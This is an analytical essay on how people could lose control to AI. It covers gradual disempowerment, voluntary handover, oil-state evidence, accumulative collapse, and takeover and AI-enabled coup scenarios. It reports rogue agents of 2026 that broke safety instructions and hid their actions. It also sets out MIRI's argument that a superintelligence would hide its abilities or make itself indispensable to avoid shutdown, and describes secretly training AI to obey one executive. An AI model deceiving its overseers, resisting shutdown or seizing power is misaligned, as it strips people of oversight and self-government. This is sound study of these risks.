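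It was an active loss, though human carelessness contributed. The panel's first explanation was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security should prevent most repeats if carelessness was the whole problem, but more capable agents might learn to plan around it if training is also to blame.

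In February 2026, the Safety Report said that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss of control risks. The summer's events don't strictly contradict this, since nobody struggled for long to regain control. But they show that a scale based on damage can give little warning, because an intrusion that people stop in time does little damage whether the agents were nearly harmless or the defenders were lucky. Stix and colleagues allow for this by calling some deviations possible "canaries in the coal mine". The UN panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it said that stopping these agents didn't guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

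Cyberattacks by AI agents don't always involve a loss of control over AI. The Harvard Crimson reports that a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites in October. As far as the report shows, the agents did what the hacker wanted.

### Displacement and loss of control compared

People could lose power to AI agents even if the agents never escaped containment. Chin and colleagues summarise three forms of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales described in 2024. In *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In *incapacitation*, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In *disenfranchisement*, they play the main part in determining humanity's future, even if they treat everyone well.

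Economic displacement overlaps most with incapacitation. If AI takes someone's job and nothing replaces the income, that person can no longer buy what they need. But displaced workers with generous incomes might be able to get more than they could before. They might also still vote on what the machines were for, in which case AI would not have disenfranchised them either. Displacement and loss of control can therefore occur in any combination:

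| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little displacement** | People do most of the work and can correct the AI they use | Everyone has a job, but nobody can correct the AI that makes the main decisions |
| **Widespread displacement** | Citizens live at leisure, own the machines and can switch them off | People have no work and live on payments from systems they cannot change |

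The leisure society is harder to achieve than it looks. In the largest version of the hypothetical economy used earlier to illustrate Restrepo's model, switching off all the machines would cut output by 99%. If that were the only way to stop the machines, citizens would probably put up with almost anything the machines did. To have real control, citizens would need to be able to turn off or replace one system while the others kept running, and to know when to do it even though none of them did the work any more.

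People can lose control to AI systems even under full employment. In a hypothetical country, people work as nurses, builders, teachers and cooks, and their wages rise every year, but AI systems set interest rates, decide who gets credit and choose where to build houses. The government once tried to change the housing policy, but the systems found a way around the instruction, and no one now understands them well enough to try again. AI has not displaced these workers, but the whole population has lost its say in how the country is run. Workers could strike, but a strike works only if somebody has the power to meet their demands.

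If economic displacement and loss of control happened together, people would depend on payments that AI systems controlled and that people could not increase or protect. Life might be comfortable if the payments happened to be generous. If they shrank, people would have neither wages to fall back on nor a government that could help.

Most of the world in 2026 is closest to the top left of the table. AI has had small effects on the American labour market, and people stopped the summer's rogue agents. Displacement and loss of control both come in degrees, so the boundaries aren't sharp. For example, a country could lose control of its financial markets while keeping control of its schools.

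### Handing over control willingly

The table leaves open what to call it when people give up control on purpose. The idea became a subject of public argument in November 2026, under the name "handoverism". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a vision, common among people in San Francisco's AI industry, in which humanity survives but entrusts its future to a benevolent superintelligence. The writer Scott Alexander has defended one version, saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity.

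Teslo objects that people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. It's hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Teslo also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

The last of these objections is about risk, and better science might answer it. The others would remain even if the AI treated people perfectly well. Their force depends on whether losing control is bad in itself or only because of what may follow, and Barrett and colleagues find that researchers disagree about this. If only the consequences matter, people lose nothing in a handover that makes everyone healthier, safer and richer, but if they also value governing themselves, they lose something that good treatment can't replace.

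Most Americans do not currently want a handover to AI, though a supporter could argue that respecting people's wishes means letting them choose one if they prefer it. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey of slightly more than 2,000 American adults, in which 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. A world without work was about as unpopular, with 65% against it and 20% in favour. In a separate AP-NORC poll, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.

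These polls are strong evidence that a handover now would lack public consent. They are weaker evidence about what people would choose after living with superintelligent AI for ten years. Many might come to trust it, as they trust a good doctor. But by then the AI might have influenced their opinions, so their agreement would be harder to interpret.

Handing over control can also be voluntary in name only, closer to surrender than to consent, when people believe they have no alternative. Teslo begins with an employee of a large AI company who said he didn't prefer permanent disempowerment but could see no other option. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. Ball said people didn't agree that this was good, but shared "the intuition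 that it is inevitable".

The AI companies deny that they want a handover. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei has also rejected handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements.

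Mowshowitz instead objects that opponents of handover have no workable plan of their own. In his view, every alternative is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. If he is right, anyone who wants both superintelligence and lasting human control has to explain what would keep that arrangement stable. If he is wrong, there is a good argument for waiting, since a society that keeps control can still hand it over later, and a permanent handover can't be reversed.

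Whether people have lost control after a handover depends mainly on whether they can revoke it. If the AI would step down when asked, they have delegated a great deal of work but can still shut the system down, as the EU Code requires. If it would refuse for their own good, they have lost control under both the EU Code and the Safety Report's definition, even though the AI would be working as intended and the Safety Report classes loss of control as a malfunction. Chin and colleagues' definition is the most demanding because it requires people to keep setting and changing their own goals. Under that definition, a population that had stopped doing so would no longer be in control, even if the AI gave it everything it wanted.

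### Rule by a few through obedient AI

Suppose that AI systems obey perfectly, but only a president and a dozen officials can give them orders. The systems collect taxes, patrol the streets and run the factories. Everyone else can complain, but only to people who have no influence.

Under most of the definitions, nobody has lost control of AI. The president controls the systems, so they aren't "outside of anyone's control", and people can direct, modify and shut down every model. RAND's definition would not apply either, because human oversight constrains the AI very effectively. Bales's idea of domination comes closer, but here the people giving the orders exercise the power through the AI systems.

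Chin and colleagues' definition handles this case better because it depends on who is in control. The president can set goals for the country and reach them, while almost nobody else can set any. In the table, the president would be on the left and the rest of the population on the right. The same distinction applies to the leisure society. If ownership of the machines and the right to switch them off gradually passed to a few families, most people would move from the left of the table to the right, even though the machines had not changed.

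Better alignment of AI systems would help prevent an active loss of control, but it wouldn't protect people from this kind of rule and could make it easier, since a dictator also needs obedient systems. An inspector who tested every system in the country might find no fault, and would discover the problem only by asking who was allowed to give the systems orders and whether a court or parliament could overrule those orders.

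## The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

A court can stop a president only if the people who carry out the president's orders choose to obey the court instead. They are mostly police officers, soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, and a ruler who loses their cooperation usually loses power. If machines that obeyed only the president did all these jobs, the court would have no way to enforce a ruling against the president.

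Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar thought to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states treat people fairly well partly because they can't run without them, and that AI could end this dependence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. The argument has six steps:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments shape our future, and they currently give people much of what they want. Nothing guarantees that they always will.
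2. People keep these systems in line by making deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and also simply by being needed.
3. If AI makes the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Each system affects the others, so when one drifts, the others tend to follow.
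6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz accepts the argument but thinks it overstates how well today's institutions serve people. He thinks they often do a terrible job, and that societies survive because they have so much surplus to waste. If he is right, being needed has never protected people very well, though losing that protection could still make things much worse.

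Most of the argument depends on the claim that people lose influence when systems stop needing them. The claim about harmful rewards could be true even if that one is false. A company that profits from compulsive gambling, for example, could use AI to find and keep more gamblers while employing as many people as before.

### Influence by choice and influence by being needed

People exercise *explicit influence* on purpose, for instance when they vote, sue a company or switch to another bank. *Implicit influence* comes from being needed. A factory owner who wants healthy, literate workers has a reason to support hospitals and schools, even if no worker asks for them. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

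Explicit influence often depends on implicit influence. A president who loses an election has to leave office because officials and soldiers would refuse an order to ignore the result. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to take part, and the coup soon collapsed. The officers had influence because the plan needed them, even though they had no vote on it.

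People have economic influence as customers and as workers. Bakers make bread because people buy it, and employers give workers weekends off and follow safety rules partly because they would otherwise struggle to find staff. Both kinds of influence would weaken if labour's share of income fell as far as it does in Restrepo's model. A construction firm choosing between flats and data centres would build for whoever could pay more, and households that lived on wages would have a shrinking share of total income.

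This could start before AI can work alone. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of people and AI. Such teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. Suppose a newspaper lets an AI system choose its stories and triples its output. Rival papers might have to do the same or lose readers. AI systems would then choose more of the news, even though every article still had a journalist's name on it.

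Culture, meaning the ideas, stories, habits and values that people pass on to one another, depends on people in a different way. Until recently, only people could invent ideas, repeat them and live by them. That limited how harmful a successful idea could be, since a sect that forbade its members to eat would soon die out. AI can now write songs, argue on both sides of an online dispute and keep a lonely person company. An idea could therefore spread widely through AI systems even if it was bad for the people who came across it.

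*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. It points to social media, where recommendation algorithms affected politics within about a decade. But the work it cites for this is from 2014, too early to cover most of what people blame on those algorithms, let alone language models. The process could just as easily start in the economy, with companies that automate first and then pay for campaigns to make automation popular.

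The state needs people to pay taxes, fight and run its offices. An official who thinks an order is wrong can delay it, leak it or resign, and governments know this when they draft orders. An automated tax office would do none of these things unless somebody had designed it to. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to make sure its citizens were represented.

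### Richer and less important

People could lose most of their influence while their lives improved. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, in which people have more than they used to but their share of wealth and influence keeps falling. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer get what they need, including food in the worst case.

The hypothetical economy used earlier to illustrate Restrepo's model can also show how the balance of power between a state and its people might change. It has 100 workers and two kinds of essential work, one or both of which computers can do. Suppose the workers own no machines and the state takes 40% of everyone's income.

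| Compute | Work computers can do | Output | Total wages | Tax revenue | Workers' share of tax | Output lost if nobody worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one kind | 100 | 50 | 40 | 50% | 100% |
| 900 | both kinds | 500 | 50 | 200 | 10% | 10% |
| 9,900 | both kinds | 5,000 | 50 | 2,000 | 1% | 1% |

The workers earn the same income and pay the same tax in every row. In the first row, a general strike would stop the economy, and a refusal to pay tax would cost the state half its revenue. In the last row, the state might not notice a strike or a tax refusal for some time.

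Now suppose that the state in the last row gives each worker 5 units a year, ten times the wage. This costs a quarter of its revenue, and the workers are richer than ever. But they now get more than nine-tenths of their income from a government that could stop paying them and lose almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues use this kind of redistribution as an example of how the systems affect one another. It is a sensible response to lost wages, but it makes people dependent on the state just as the state stops needing them.

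The companies that own the machines pay 99% of the tax. They would have the money and the motive to oppose higher taxes, through lobbying and through the media people use to form their opinions. If they succeeded, they would have even more money to spend on the next campaign.

None of this makes absolute disempowerment inevitable. In the last row, the state could match everybody's old wages for 1% of output, so a government would need only a little goodwill to keep people comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues are less optimistic, because they think human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources. The two views can be reconciled, because supporting people might cost very little as a share of output and still require a great deal of land, water and energy. Adding more computers doesn't make these resources more plentiful. If data centres and farms wanted the same land, food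 could become expensive in an otherwise rich world.

It also matters who owns the machines. If the 100 workers owned them in equal shares, they would receive all the profits and could presumably replace the managers. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen responded to the argument by assuming that people would own AI and therefore control it. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their AI act on its own, because those who insist on directing it will lose to those who don't. These owners might still collect the profits, as passive shareholders do. But ownership is a legal right, and it protects people only while some institution is willing to enforce it. A state that no longer needed its citizens could stop protecting their shares, just as it could stop paying their benefits.

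Wise and faithful AI advisers could also help by telling people whether they were losing control and what to do about it. People would then be much less likely to gradually lose power without noticing. But even with excellent advice, a worker in the last row would still have very little to bargain with.

### What oil states can tell us

Governments funded by oil are the closest thing to a real test of this argument, because they can raise a lot of money from the work of few people. Political scientists call them *rentier states* because they are funded by rents, meaning income from owning a resource. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and reward supporters, so citizens have less to bargain with and less reason to complain. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross reported that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic.

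Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed this. Oil-rich countries might be authoritarian for older reasons unrelated to oil, so Haber and Menaldo used statistical models that account for lasting differences between countries. In data going back as far as 1800, they found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of the years in the data provide little evidence about oil, since no country produced $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with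 more than $500 of oil per person as producers, the rate for other countries was five times as high.

They also objected to how Haber and Menaldo used the histories of 53 resource-reliant states. Most of these states had become more democratic over time, which Haber and Menaldo took as evidence against a resource curse. But countries without oil had moved further toward democracy.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change after 1980 to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the profits went to rulers. If this explanation is right, producing oil did little harm to democracy until governments received the proceeds.

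AI could follow either pattern. A government that owned or heavily taxed a large AI industry would have a source of money like oil. A government whose country rented AI from foreign companies would have no such income and would still need to tax whatever its citizens earned. That might preserve the citizens' influence over the government, but the government could be too poor and too dependent on the companies to resist them.

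The oil evidence mainly concerns autocracies. Andersen and Ross consider the most credible version of the claim to be that autocracies are less likely to become democratic when they collect a lot of oil revenue. This doesn't imply that a democracy will become an autocracy if it gets rich without taxing its people. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still is one.

Norway is good evidence that established democratic habits can survive a very large independent income. But the Norwegian state has always needed its citizens. Most of them work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their wages, and they also staff the ministries, the courts and the army. A country that could replace all of these people would be in a different position. No such country exists, since even the most oil-dependent monarchies need oil workers, guards and officials.

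### Being needed is not enough

Some historical evidence suggests that rulers listen to people whose help they need. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers, who were often at war, had to bargain with the people who could supply money and soldiers, and that representative institutions grew partly out of these bargains. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. If countries fought most wars with drones and software, future campaigners could no longer use that argument.

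But rulers have also needed people and given them little in return. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. Kuwait and Qatar rely heavily on migrant workers who have almost no say in how either country is run. Tilly himself contrasted states that bargained with merchants, who could move their money elsewhere, with states such as Russia that forced peasants to provide what the ruler wanted. People seem to gain influence when a ruler needs something they can refuse to give.

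This version of the claim is narrower than the original but easier to defend, and it relies more on people's ability to refuse than on the tax they pay. Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He cites Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican candidate for US president, who told donors that 47% of Americans paid no income tax and that it wasn't his job to worry about them. Those people could still vote, and Romney lost. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people's influence comes more from what they could do if pushed too far, such as striking, rebelling or not turning up to work.

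Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. Most do no paid work and few could fight, yet governments spend huge sums to keep them happy. However, pensioners live among workers who love them and who expect to grow old themselves. If a government abolished pensions, the people who run its hospitals and power stations would be furious. Pensioners therefore show that a minority, or even a fairly large group, can keep its influence without working, but they are much weaker evidence that people would keep theirs if no one worked.

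Governments have sometimes extended the vote for reasons that had little to do with need. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without requiring them to serve as soldiers. Campaigners persuaded enough people that excluding women was wrong, and such ideas might protect people in an automated society too. Its leaders could keep holding elections because they believed in them, or because they had relatives who voted. This is the best reason to doubt that people must lose their influence once institutions stop needing them. However, people would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines, and would have much less power to respond if later leaders lacked it.

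### Collapse instead of drift

AI could also undermine institutions while people are still badly needed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligence suddenly causes disaster, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative version, many smaller harms from different AI systems gradually weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

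Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Governments and companies watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then AI-driven cyberattacks hit power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who trust no source of information can't agree on what to do, and countries busy with riots at home fail to help one another. Some of the conflicts that follow grow into larger wars.

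In the decisive account, a single superintelligence causes the damage. It can reach every part of society at once and becomes harder to stop as its power grows. In the accumulative account, several AI systems each damage a few parts of society. The damage then spreads along particular connections, for example from power grids to financial markets, and society gradually loses its ability to repair itself.

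Kasirzadeh's accumulative account also differs from gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which the power supply and the trains might work perfectly while people have no say in how they are run. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the power fails and people are needed to restore it. The accumulative account therefore doesn't require AI to replace most people, and it could hold even if the claim that institutions serve people because they need them were false.

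Its weakest point is that it requires the collapse to be permanent. Past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are much more closely connected, and cites the way COVID-19 disrupted supply chains and daily life around the world. Those connections would explain why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The pandemic was a global shock that didn't bring civilisation down.

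The scenario would be useful for predicting how AI could cause a disaster even if the collapse were only temporary. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that many people in debates about AI safety think too narrowly about how a catastrophe might happen. Gradual disempowerment and accumulative collapse could also occur together. For example, a country that had replaced most of its engineers and officials would have fewer people who knew what to do when the power failed.

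### Would people let it happen?

Most of us would expect people to fight back well before they had lost everything. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for neglecting this. Jedlička argues that every feedback loop in their accounts makes the danger worse. Real societies also have loops that reduce it. People who lose their jobs or their freedom get angry, form movements and demand changes, and their opponents organise in response.

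Jedlička's examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt companies' training data. Jedlička expects future resistance to be stronger, since AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. But companies and workers who depend on AI could form a powerful opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists".

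Countries would also respond differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union may cope better with job losses because of its tradition of social protection and workers' rights, while the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies introduce AI and what people hear about it. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. These systems are unlikely to all drift in the same direction at the same speed, so a loss of influence in one country might serve as a warning to the others.

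Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect the technology, perhaps before the breakthrough arrives. A widely believed prediction that AI will disempower people could then prove false because people acted on it.

Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose scenario includes protests and riots and whose account allows for temporary recoveries. But in that scenario, the protests only add to the chaos, and when citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it. Jedlička is right that neither account gives much attention to successful resistance.

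Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI would make revolts easier to suppress. Jedlička acknowledges that their paper makes this assumption but thinks they say too little about conflict. The assumption is plausible if security forces no longer need people. When the British government used soldiers against the Luddites, it had to consider whether they would obey. A government with automated forces wouldn't have to worry about soldiers disobeying, though it would have to trust the automated systems.

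Recent resistance to AI also gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. This came less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, which is fast by the standards of labour history. But the strike worked because the studios still needed writers. If AI could have written everything the studios wanted to film, even a strike lasting years would have put little pressure on them. Many of the forces that Jedlička expects to oppose disempowerment would therefore weaken as disempowerment advanced.

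Sabotage is an exception, because people don't need to be useful to do damage. Even in a fully automated economy, a few angry people could cut a data centre's power lines. The influence this gave them would depend on how well machines could guard the lines.

The other reply is that any country that held back would fall behind its competitors. If one country automated and grew by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, while another of the same initial size protected human work and grew by 3%, the first economy would be nearly four times as large as the second after ten years. The cautious country might then have to automate to defend itself. Mowshowitz thinks stopping this process would take even more coordination than preventing companies from developing the AI.

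This is a strong argument that countries will automate, but a weaker one that their citizens will lose their influence. A country could automate its factories and even its army while keeping its elections. For competition to destroy elections as well, listening to citizens would have to weaken a country against its rivals. It might, if voters often chose to slow automation down or to spend a large part of the national income on themselves. But a country that spent only a few per cent of its income on supporting its people would be at a small disadvantage, and small disadvantages don't usually decide which countries survive. They could matter more if the rivalry lasted for centuries or if a war was very close.

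Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. A failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades, and events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before a sudden revolt. Jedlička mainly objects to the idea of a smooth, uniform decline. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that the decline would be much less smooth and still expect the same outcome, as long as most revolts failed and the successful ones didn't last.

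### Which steps need a rapid jump

Kulveit and colleagues do not mention a sudden jump in capability in any of the six steps of their argument. Whether their claims about how societies work now are true does not depend on further AI progress. The claim that AI pursues harmful rewards more effectively requires only AI that is better than what a company already uses. People would stop being needed only if AI could do nearly all important work, including the work of soldiers and officials, but AI could take five years or fifty to reach that level.

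"Gradual" can still be fast. Mowshowitz points out that the word is relative to an overnight takeover. He reports that Benjamin Todd thought the process might take five to ten years, which is one or two terms for most parliaments.

Whether people can resist in time depends mostly on how fast AI advances. British trade unions gained secure legal status in 1871, 60 years after the Luddites began breaking machines. The Hollywood writers were much quicker, but they already had a union, a contract to renegotiate and work that no machine could do well enough. People without those advantages would have to build organisations first, and strikes might become less effective while they did so.

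Workers might also act too late because they were doing well. If wages rose before they collapsed, as in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, workers would have the most bargaining power while they had little to complain about. If that period were short, most workers might not realise that they needed to use their power until they had lost it.

The order in which AI replaces people could matter as much as the speed. If AI replaced office workers long before soldiers and police officers, a government that ignored millions of angry citizens would still need other citizens to control them, as the plotters in Moscow did. A slow advance would lengthen the time between these replacements and let people secure legal guarantees while soldiers and police could still refuse orders. After a rapid jump, a government might be able to replace its clerks, police and soldiers within the same few years.

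## How a sudden lead in AI could override states and laws

A government that replaced its clerks, police and soldiers with AI within a few years could ignore its own citizens, but it would still face other countries with armies and AI of their own. In a sudden loss of control, one person, group or AI system gets so far ahead that other countries can't stop it either.

Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination" (quoted in *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace, 2014, from an online reading group on his book). Whether a lead is decisive depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening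 to destroy it. North Korea, for example, can threaten to destroy cities, but it can't tell the rest of the world what to do.

The argument that AI could give someone this kind of advantage has four premises:

1. A capability jump gives one holder a large lead over everyone else.
2. The holder can turn the lead into military, economic or persuasive power.
3. Nobody else can respond in time.
4. The holder uses this power to take control.

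If all four are true, laws no longer bind the holder, because nobody is strong enough to enforce them. The holder could be an AI system with goals of its own, or a few people whose AI does exactly what they tell it.

### An AI system that takes power for itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has studied AI risk for more than two decades, defends the first version. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, we should expect human extinction.

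MIRI's case for the fourth premise starts with the point that a useful AI, one that can finish long, difficult projects, has to keep finding ways around obstacles. For almost any goal, people who might switch the system off or change its goals are obstacles, and more resources help. A superintelligence therefore wouldn't have to hate people to take power from them, as long as its goals differed from theirs.

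MIRI thinks a rapid jump in AI capability would make human institutions irrelevant, because developers train AI systems to behave in certain ways but have no method for giving a system a particular goal or checking that it has that goal. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but they came to like sweet food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Developers can't settle what goals a system has by testing it, since a system that isn't yet able to take over has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

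To support the second premise, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about 200 years of research in a week, and they would defeat us for the same reason a modern army would defeat an 11th-century one. MIRI considers this a minimum for superintelligence. This scenario far exceeds the "country of geniuses" that Amodei describes, whose members would each do ten weeks' to two years' work in a week.

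On the third premise, MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities until it can strike decisively, or to make itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off. It could also prepare many takeover attempts at once, and only one would need to succeed.

The rogue agents of 2026 give this account some support, since the UN panel found that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they have done. But people caught those agents. MIRI replies that the first systems to try deception are bad at it, so observers dismiss the danger too soon. That could be true, but it makes MIRI's prediction hard to test on weaker systems, because neither good behaviour nor a clumsy failure would be evidence against it. The prediction rests mostly on a theory of how goals work, and a reliable way to read an AI system's goals would do more to confirm or refute it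 than behavioural tests would.

### A few people with obedient AI

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) distinguishes an AI takeover, in which misaligned superhuman AI seizes power for itself, from an AI-enabled coup, in which superhuman AI seizes power for a small group it obeys. The second version of the argument changes little except the fourth premise, which now requires an ambitious person in the right position instead of a theory of AI goals. Davidson and colleagues think that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country led in superhuman AI.

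A coup might begin without any fighting. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that a head of state could push for military AI that puts their commands above the law, and that competition with other countries could rush such systems into service without proper safeguards.

A company far ahead in AI could gain power by selling its AI or by refusing to sell it. If it sold its AI, the police and the army might need that AI to protect the country, which Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. The company could then secretly train the AI to obey its chief executive. Alternatively, the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that could threaten even the US military.

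Institutions would become irrelevant in the same way whether an AI or a person using AI took power. Parliament could still pass laws and courts could still issue rulings, but they couldn't remove the AI or person in charge. Only an AI takeover would take control away from all humans. After a human takeover, the ruler could choose to restore elections, and an heir or a disloyal colleague might do so later, unless AI also allowed the ruler to stay in power indefinitely. A human takeover is not necessarily better for everyone else, and Davidson has argued that a takeover by one person might even be worse than a takeover by AI.

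MIRI doesn't believe the second version is possible with today's methods, because whoever built a superintelligence would not really control it. If that is right, a dictator who tried to conquer the world with superintelligence would accidentally bring about the first version.

### How likely is rule by fewer than 25 people?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem in time, so the overall chance is lower for anyone who doubts either assumption. For example, someone who gave each a 50% chance would put the overall chance at about 6%.

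Torges considers a group to be in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. A group that set the goals of the AI systems running the world and then retired would still be in control by this definition. The estimate leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which nobody deliberately seizes power.

More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who allies with a leading AI company. Torges also considers a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government, which could notice the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

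An autocrat already commands the army and faces few legal checks, but autocracies are behind in most aspects of AI. They might catch up by stealing models, sabotaging competitors or investing huge sums, and the leading countries could respond with export controls, better security or sabotage of their own. Torges gives this route a 2–10% chance. The route doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capability. Torges thinks autocracies would have a better chance if superintelligence took longer to arrive, because their high savings rates and lighter regulation would then matter more.

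Torges based these estimates on intuition and a simple model whose inputs are also what he calls "gut estimates". He got the 23% total by adding the midpoints of wide ranges. The estimate for almost every route also depends on a 70% chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a figure he doesn't defend in detail. Halving that figure would cut the total nearly in half. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because he gives reasons for it that readers can check, such as the power governments have over companies.

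### How long would a lead last?

No one currently has the lead that the first premise requires. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. If the gaps stayed this small, rivals would soon have any ability the leader used to gain power, and could use it to defend themselves.

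Cotra replies that a lead of a few months could be enough during a jump, because the same lead in time would become a much larger lead in ability. Suppose a company is three months ahead. If AI capability doubles every year on some index, the leader's AI is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the leader's AI is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every two weeks, the leader's AI is about 90 times as capable.

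The rival could still reach the leader's present level three months later. A lead like this is decisive only if the leader can use those three months to stop the rival from catching up, for example by disabling its data centres or persuading a government to shut it down. The first premise therefore doesn't support the conclusion without the second. The first premise also depends on how *r*, the returns to software research, behaves in practice, because the gap would reach this size only if progress kept accelerating.

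Having several companies with equally good AI would not guarantee safety either. Cotra describes a world in which the American and Chinese armed forces both depend on misaligned AI. The two countries' systems might have different goals and still cooperate against both governments.

### Turning a lead into power

A lead in software doesn't immediately produce weapons or factories. MIRI accepts that an AI civilisation thinking 10,000 times as fast as ours wouldn't develop technology 10,000 times as fast, just as a car 100 times faster wouldn't make grocery shopping 100 times faster. Suppose a new weapon takes people ten years to develop, eight for thinking and two for building and testing. Thinking 10,000 times as fast would cut the eight years to about seven hours, but the weapon would still take two years to build and test.

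MIRI replies that fast thinkers would find ways to test less. Engineers who design space probes can't test a new version every day, so they plan carefully and run simulations. If AI cut building and testing time by three-quarters in the same way, the weapon would be ready in six months. MIRI also expects superintelligence to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, because they are faster to test and can copy themselves. This is the most speculative part of the case, since nobody has built such machines.

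Taking over the world economy would take longer. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company earns as much as 1% of world income and no country earns more than a quarter. A company with 1% would have to double its output almost seven times to overtake the rest of the world, even if no other economy grew. That would take nearly seven years at one doubling a year, or nearly seven months at one doubling a month, a rate no factory-based economy has come close to.

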